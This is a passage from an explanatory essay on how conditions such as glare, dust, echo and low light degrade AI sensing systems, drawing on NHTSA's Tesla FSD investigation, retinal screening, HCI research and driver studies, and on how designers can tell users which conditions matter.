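Google's team later reduced the price of refusal without lowering the limit. In the last version of the project that Mozannar describes, an ophthalmologist graded the images that the system could not, so the photograph travelled instead of the patient. Mozannar treats this as an example of *learning to defer*, in which developers train the model together with a second component that decides which cases to pass on. In simplified form, they minimise

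$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1 - r(x))\,C_{\text{model}}(x) + r(x)\,C_{\text{expert}}(x)\big],$$

where $r(x)$ is 1 if case $x$ goes to the expert and 0 if the model decides, and the two costs include errors, time and travel. When passing a case on means a long journey, $C_{\text{expert}}$ is high and the system should abstain less. When it means sending a file, the system can afford to abstain more often.

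A later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, found that the system performed about as well as retina specialists in community screening. When the system flagged a patient, it was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the specialists. According to the study, anyone introducing such a system still has to take local conditions and working routines into account.

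### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

A US investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises, also centres on degradation detection. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely only on cameras, and it added a degradation detection system through a software update.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

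On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, with six more incidents under review. It also narrows the suspected defect. The concern in 2024 was that the system's controls did not react properly to poor visibility, while the current concern is that the degradation detection system fails to detect the problem and warn the driver.

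In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in which FSD alerted the driver too late to react or detected nothing wrong. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A check based on confidence in detected objects would help little in such cases, because there is no detected object whose confidence could be checked.

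The drivers could see the glare or the dust, but not its effect on the cameras. A driver who squints into a low sun but can still make out the car in front has little reason to suspect that the cameras have lost it, especially if the display shows no warning. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, similarly says that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

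Tesla says FSD requires drivers to pay attention and intervene when necessary. It began work on an improved detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla concluded from its analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. When the agency upgraded the investigation, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

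In its closing document for the first stage, NHTSA also mentions Tesla's claim, made on an April 2025 earnings call, that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. The agency asks in its July letter for a technical description, test results, and Tesla's view on whether the capability would have helped in each crash. If "photon-counting" means using the sensor's raw measurements instead of a processed picture, it could preserve detail that the processing throws away. It could not recover detail from pixels the sun had already saturated, and it would do little about dust between the camera and the car in front.

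Much of the letter concerns the alerts. It asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether Tesla studied how this affected drivers' ability to recognise that they need to intervene. The question doesn't establish that the change made driving less safe, and Tesla might have made the alert quieter because too many were false. Tesla also has to state the confidence threshold that triggers each alert, whether drivers can dismiss it, how long the system takes to recognise a hazard such as fog once it comes into view, and how long it then takes to warn the driver.

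The agency has also requested the figures needed for the alert calculation above. It wants counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms for two versions of the system, and a list of every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking, with any loss in correct detections that followed. The nine crashes alone can't show how well the detector works, because they don't include cases where an alert prevented a crash. There may also have been more than nine, since Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that the agency thinks could have led to under-reporting.

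The public may never see Tesla's answers. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked to keep marked parts of its first response secret, and a later response has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). In its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 requests in the July letter, including those on alert design and false detections. The question about the colour and the chime kept its original deadline of 12 August.

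The investigation had apparently led to no recall by mid-October 2026, since the March upgrade is the latest step in the timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). The article also describes a weakness in a different check, the cabin camera that monitors whether the driver is paying attention. According to Tesla's manual, this monitoring does not activate in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Low sun can therefore impair the road-facing cameras and, because drivers put on sunglasses, the driver monitoring too.

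## How to tell users which conditions matter

Users can often fix the conditions that interfere with an AI system if they know about them. The resident could get the door camera to name her in its alerts again by drawing a curtain across the sunny window. But she would first have to notice the glare and realise that it was why her name was missing. Designers therefore have to get users to act on conditions they haven't noticed or haven't connected with the failure.

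### Ideas from earlier sensing systems

On an ordinary computer, a flashing cursor shows where typed text will appear, and a greyed-out menu item shows that a command is unavailable. In 2002, systems that respond to gestures, voices or locations had no such conventions. That year, *Making Sense of Sensing Systems*, by Bellotti, Back and colleagues, listed five questions that users of these systems need to be able to answer: how to address the system, whether it is ready for their input, how to make it act on the right thing, whether it is doing what they wanted, and how to avoid or undo mistakes.

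When a system reacts to changes in light or sound that users don't notice, it is especially hard for them to know whether the system is ready and whether it is doing the right thing. Many voice assistants switch on a light when they detect their name, which shows that the microphone is on but not that the recording is clear enough to transcribe. Bellotti and colleagues describe an early system that gave people more information. The research laboratory EuroPARC placed monitors beside the cameras in its public areas, so anyone who saw themselves on a screen knew they were on camera. The screen would also have shown them if their face was in shadow.

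None of the five questions is about the surroundings, so an interface could address all of them in a quiet showroom and still fail in a kitchen. A designer has to ask them again for each condition that affects the system.

*Expected, Sensed, and Desired* (Benford, Schnädelbach and colleagues, 2005) offers a way to find the conditions that matter. Designers compare the movements that people naturally make, the movements that the computer can measure and the movements that the application needs. Problems tend to arise where these don't overlap. In one system that Benford and colleagues built, visitors pointed flashlights at a poster of the solar system, a camera tracked the beam, and a loudspeaker played a description of the planet it lit. Designers could expect people to switch lamps on and off and to open doors, but the resulting changes in the room's light could fool the tracking software.

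When people do something natural that the system can't measure, the designer can improve the sensors, prevent the action, switch the application to a less demanding mode, tell the user about the limits, or do nothing and assume that people will adapt. Doing nothing is sometimes reasonable. Benford and colleagues point out that people soon learn that turning a computer mouse on the spot has no effect on the cursor, but they learn this because the result is immediate and always the same. The resident gets only one alert each time she comes home, and her name may be missing for several reasons, so she could go months without working out that the sun is the cause.

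The framework deals with movement, but it extends easily to light and sound. A designer can list the conditions that are normal in a kitchen, those in which the product has to work and those its microphone can handle. Someone speaking from the sink with the tap running probably belongs on the first two lists but not the third. Benford and colleagues also advise designers to try to fool their own sensors, which would help fill in the third list.

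### Showing where the sensing is uneven

*Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing* (Chalmers and MacColl, 2003) uses "seams" to mean the places where a system's physical limits become apparent. Designers usually try to hide seams, but seamful design shows some of them so that people can take them into account.

The signal bars on a mobile phone, for example, are worth showing because people can do something about a weak signal. Someone with one bar can walk to the window before making a call, without knowing anything about radio. The same phone normally hides the moment when it switches from one transmitter to another, because most people have no use for that information. Chalmers and MacColl don't claim that showing a seam is always better than hiding it.

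Hiding a system's uncertainty can also mislead people. In a museum trial in Glasgow, one visitor walked through the exhibition with a handheld computer while two others explored it online, and all three could see one another's positions on a map. Ultrasound located the walking visitor to within 0.52 metres half the time and 1.83 metres 95% of the time, but the map showed an exact position, which sometimes jumped by up to 2 metres. This made it hard for the online visitors to tell what the walking visitor was looking at, though they partly solved the problem by talking. Chalmers and MacColl suggest that a blurred area on the map might have been more useful than a point.

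A system can follow at least four policies when it displays uncertain information. A pessimistic system shows only information known to be correct, an optimistic one shows everything as if it were correct, a cautious one shows how uncertain the information is, and an opportunistic one exploits the uncertainty, for example to make people pause and reflect. A door camera that sends a "Person" alert whenever it can't confirm a name is close to the pessimistic policy. A resident who reads that alert at work can't tell whether a stranger is at her door or her daughter is standing in front of a bright window. A cautious alert might read "Person, face too dark to identify". She still wouldn't know who is there, but she would know why the name is missing.

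### Three guidelines for AI systems

Three of the 18 guidelines by Amershi and colleagues apply directly to this problem. Guideline 2 is to make clear how well the system can do what it can do, including how often it may make mistakes. Guideline 10 is to ask for clarification or reduce the service gracefully when it is unclear what the user wants. Guideline 11 is to give the user access to an explanation of why the system behaved as it did. In a study in which 49 design practitioners examined 20 products, one participant cited a music app that introduces its suggestions with "we think you'll like" as an example of guideline 2.

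Such hedging shows that the app can be wrong, but not when. An average error rate has the same weakness. Suppose a door camera recognises 95% of familiar faces in even light and 60% of them against a bright window. If a fifth of all visits are backlit, the camera is right 88% of the time. But for a resident who always comes home with the sun behind her, it is right only 60% of the time. A statement under guideline 2 is useful to her only if it gives separate figures for the conditions that matter.

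Guideline 10, as worded, concerns doubt about the user's goals. Poor sound can create this doubt, because an assistant that may have misheard "turn on" can't be sure what the user asked for. An early draft of the guidelines also included telling the user when to take control and falling back on a human where appropriate. The researchers found few examples of either in the products they inspected, decided that both were instances of guideline 10, and dropped them as separate items. Designers of driver-assistance systems would benefit from restoring them, because a driver who has to take over needs more than a gracefully reduced service.

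An explanation under guideline 11 has to refer to something the user can recognise. "Confidence 0.78" explains very little, since the light, a scarf or a new haircut could have lowered the number. "Face too dark" is much more useful, but the device can show that message only if it has measured the brightness of the face.

Microsoft (2019) also published the guidelines as a set of cards, noting that designers need not treat them as a checklist, that the guidelines sometimes conflict, and that voice interaction may need additional ones. For example, a voice assistant could explain every failure aloud, but the explanations would soon interrupt people more than the failures do.

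### Four ways to inform the user

A designer can show the user what the sensor receives, send a message explaining the cause and the remedy, visibly reduce the service, or describe the limits in advance. We can compare these options using the kitchen where the resident removed a rug and curtains. She barely hears the added echo, but her voice assistant now mishears some commands she gives from across the room.

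#### A live view

A live view works well for many cameras. If the resident looked at the door camera's live view at four o'clock, she would probably see that her face was dark. The manufacturer doesn't have to build software to detect the cause, because the user can find it herself. However, she has to look at the right moment, and a picture is of little use to someone with poor sight.

Sound is harder to show in this way. The assistant could play back its recording, but she would easily understand the voice, since people cope well with the early echoes in a room. The recording might sound better than the original if the device had applied noise suppression. A live transcript on her phone would be more useful. She would see "turn on" when she had said "turn off", and after trying the same command from different places she might work out that distance mattered. The low-vision navigation app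 in *NavSight in the Wild* also shows users what it has detected, by outlining paths, and some of them learned from the outlines that shadows caused it to make mistakes.

A live view of the input therefore suits problems that people can recognise once they see or hear them. For other problems, showing how the model interpreted the input works better.

#### A message with a cause and a remedy

Augmented-reality apps, which place virtual objects in a phone's view of a real room, have some of the clearest messages of this kind. The phone works out its position by tracking visual details such as corners, and it loses track if the room is too dark. ARCore, Google's toolkit for such apps, then reports the reason to the app. Epic Games, which makes software for building games, lists the reasons in its documentation with a remedy for each. They include insufficient light, excessive motion and insufficient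 features (too few details to track). The remedy for insufficient light is to move to a brighter area.

App designers have to turn these codes into messages people understand. Google's *UI elements* suggests "Too dark to scan", followed by advice to turn on the lights or find a well-lit spot. It recommends explaining what went wrong without blaming the user, especially if the explanation helps people avoid the error in future. Apple's *Augmented reality* suggests "Try turning on more lights and moving around" instead of "Insufficient features".

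Apple's message leaves out the cause. That may be an advantage, because a phone can find too few details to track in a dark room or in front of a blank wall, and the advice covers both. Users learn more from Google's message if its diagnosis is right, but if it is wrong, they may turn on lamps while the phone is still pointing at a white wall.

The kitchen presents the same choice. Errors could come from the echo, the extractor fan or both, and a device with one microphone may have trouble distinguishing them. "Try coming closer" is good advice in either case, because it makes the resident's voice stronger relative to both. But the message doesn't mention the echo, so it won't prompt her to hang the curtains again. If the device can measure echo reliably, it could add that the room has become more echoey since last month.

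The wording also has to allow for the difference between people and sensors. Someone in a room that looks bright to her may dismiss "too dark" as a fault, whereas "too dark for the camera" is consistent with what she sees. The echo will be there every day, so a message after every misheard command would quickly become a nuisance. One message after several failures in a row would probably be enough.

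#### A visible reduction of service

When the sound is poor, the assistant could also keep setting timers and playing music as usual but ask for confirmation before it unlocks a door or orders groceries. Suppose it mishears one command in ten. If it confirmed every command, the resident would answer ten questions for each error it caught. If only one command in twenty could cause real trouble, confirming just those would protect her from the worst mistakes with one question per twenty commands.

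The reduction has to be visible. If the assistant just stopped unlocking the door in an echoing room, the resident would face another unexplained change in behaviour. Benford and colleagues faced this problem with a display on wheels that visitors pushed around a castle site to see a 3D reconstruction of the castle. They proposed that, where satellite positioning was poor, the display should either ask visitors to confirm where they were or show a panorama from a fixed viewpoint. Visitors would not expect a fixed panorama to change as they moved, so it would not seem broken.

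#### Advance documentation

Apple advises app makers to explain at the start how people's surroundings can affect the experience. Google lists conditions that limit ARCore, including dim lighting, extremely bright environments and reflective surfaces. A setup guide for the kitchen assistant could also warn that hard floors and bare windows cause more errors.

Such a guide helps people decide whether to buy a product and where to put it. It would not help the resident much, because she read it when her rug and curtains were still in place. To use it now, she would have to remember the sentence about floors, realise that her kitchen had changed and connect the two.

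The table summarises the differences.

| Means | What the device needs | What the user has to do | In the echoing kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live view | A screen or playback | Look or listen, then find the cause | A transcript shows the errors but not the echo |
| Message with cause and remedy | Reliable detection of the problem | Follow the advice | "Try coming closer" helps with echo and noise |
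| Visible reduction of service | An estimate of how far to rely on the input | Confirm some commands or use another control | Extra questions before risky actions |
| Advance documentation | Nothing while in use | Read it, remember it and apply it later | Useful when choosing a place, easily forgotten afterwards |

### Experiments with drivers

Most experiments on whether such information helps have used driving simulators. Helldin and colleagues (2013) had 59 Swedish drivers use a simulated automated car in snow. One group saw a row of seven bars that showed how able the car was to keep driving itself, and the other group did not. Drivers who saw the bars trusted the automation less and spent more time looking away from the road, but they took control faster when they needed to.

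Lower trust was probably an improvement in this case, because the car was having trouble in the snow. The aim is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's reliability. In another simulator experiment, a symbol that appeared when the automation was uncertain gave drivers more time before a collision when the automation failed, and those drivers trusted it more. A change in average trust therefore doesn't show whether a display works, and drivers' behavior when the automation fails is more informative.

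In *Automation transparency*, Kunze (2019) tested a display that showed a stylised heartbeat with a number beside it while drivers did a visual search task. The display helped drivers calibrate their trust and understand the situation before it became critical, and they took over more safely. Their eye movements suggested that they adjusted how closely they watched according to the level of uncertainty. But the display also significantly increased their workload and interfered with the search task, which matters because part of the appeal of an automated car is that the driver can do other things.

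More detail may add to users' workload. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving*, showed drivers a separate level of uncertainty for each of several functions of the car. Less experienced drivers benefited most when taking over control. In interviews, drivers indicated that the extra workload was a major obstacle. Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing user experience and safety in the context of automated driving*, also notes that drivers have to look straight at most of these displays, so they are likely to miss a change while doing something else, which is when they most need to know about it.

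In an experiment on automated advice, information about the system's confidence had no overall effect on how well people performed. When confidence was low, people took longer to decide, found the work harder, and rejected more of both the wrong advice and the right advice. The information made them more cautious in general but did not help them pick out the errors.

It may still be better to give people uncertain information than to withhold it. One test used a device that signaled nearby events to drivers with impaired vision. People performed better when the device passed on uncertain detections, marked as such, than when it passed on only those above a confidence threshold. They accepted the uncertain signals about as readily as signals from a fully confident system that was always accurate. This supports the cautious policy of Chalmers and MacColl over the pessimistic one, at least for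 people who would otherwise have very little information.

Live views can also raise trust without showing whether it is deserved. *Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving* (Haeuslschmid, von Buelow and colleagues, 2017) compared ways of showing passengers how an automated car interprets its surroundings. A miniature model of the scene raised trust more than an animated chauffeur or a plain display of the car's indicators. Such a model could help passengers notice a vehicle the car has failed to detect, but only if they compare the model with the road. Passengers who don't may trust the car just because they enjoy watching the display.

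These studies support telling drivers how reliable the automation is, with some reservations. Researchers can make a simulated display match the danger every time, but a real system has to detect its own problems and may fail to, as the regulator's investigation of Tesla suggests. Most displays also showed the level of uncertainty but not its cause. A driver can respond to "low reliability" by taking the wheel, but the resident in her kitchen has no such general response. She needs to know whether to come closer, turn off the fan or use the switch instead.

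Surveys suggest that people don't learn a system's limits just by owning it. In a 2018 survey for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, nearly 80% of drivers with blind-spot monitoring didn't know its limits or thought it could do things it couldn't, such as reliably detect cyclists or cars passing at high speed. These drivers presumably had an owner's manual that explained the system. People may have become more familiar with such features since then, but the survey gives little reason to rely on documentation alone.

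### What documentation can require

Documentation may work better for the professionals between the developer and the user. In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which should report how a model's performance varies with relevant factors, including the groups of people concerned, the instruments that capture the input and the environment in which the model runs. Their example of an environmental factor is low light, which often makes face detection systems less accurate. For cameras, the instruments include the lens, the exposure settings and the software that processes the picture.

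If a face model's card listed its accuracy at several levels of backlighting, the door camera's manufacturer could test those levels in its own product and decide when to show "face too dark". The card's format doesn't guarantee this information, and the cards for current voice models, for example, include little about noise. Even a complete card covers only the factors that someone thought to test, and a model's results can change with a different camera.

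The EU's AI Act requires some of this disclosure. Under Article 13, providers of high-risk AI systems must supply instructions for use that state the expected level of accuracy and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. For a system that relies on a camera, those circumstances could well include glare or flickering lamps. The paired tests described earlier would give providers the figures to put in the instructions. But if the duty covers only known circumstances, a provider that does little testing may have less to disclose.

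The instructions are for *deployers*, the people and organisations, such as hospitals, that use a system professionally. This generally excludes a resident with a doorbell. Many household products also fall outside the high-risk category, and the Act leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle law. The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as certain kinds of biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

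A deployer that receives such instructions still has to pass them on in a form its staff can use. A nurse at a busy clinic is unlikely to read a document about room lighting between patients, but a manager who has read it might buy blinds for the screening room.

### Who should deal with the problem

Some engineers would object that this puts the work on the wrong people. Users didn't choose the training data or the camera, and they have other things to do. They also ignore many warnings, as the clinicians who overrode medication alerts did. A manufacturer could even issue a warning to avoid paying for a repair, then point to the warning when something went wrong. On this view, a kitchen assistant that fails when a rug is missing is a bad product even if it warns users about the rug.

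An example with invented figures supports the objection. Suppose echo causes 100 failures a month across a group of households. Better training data would prevent 60 of them, even if users never read a message about echo. A message with advice that would prevent 90% of the failures if everyone followed it would prevent only 27 if 30% of people did. An engineer with a limited budget should therefore improve the training first.

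Developers have reason to send the message as well, because 40 failures remain. If the advice works as well on them as on the others, it prevents about 11 more and leaves 29. Developers usually can't remove all sensitivity. No training can recover detail from pixels that the sun has saturated, and a robot that learns to ignore all changes in colour can no longer sort red balls from blue ones. Chalmers and MacColl similarly argue that designers can buy better cameras and improve phone coverage, but will always have finite resources for sensing and computation.

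The engineers' view fits conditions that people can't perceive or control. Nobody can be expected to look out for ultrasound or to choose lamps by their flicker rate. The view also fits cases where the person at risk isn't the user, such as a pedestrian in a reflective jacket, who will never see a message in the car. Finally, it fits problems that are simple to repair. If a camera can detect mains flicker and adjust its exposure, asking the owner to find the right setting only adds a chance of error.

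Telling users about a condition makes most sense when they can change it easily, have time to do so and lose little if they ignore the advice. Examples are curtains, lamps, rugs and the position of a smart speaker. Users may also know things the device can't measure, for example that the builders next door will be gone by Friday.

A manufacturer can reduce the glare from a low sun but can't always remove it, and the driver can't control it. The driver can take over from the system if the warning comes early enough, but at motorway speed a delay of a few seconds may be too long. The car should therefore slow down as soon as it detects the glare, without waiting for her to respond. If it can't detect glare reliably, she may get no warning, so the manufacturer has to limit where and when the system may operate.
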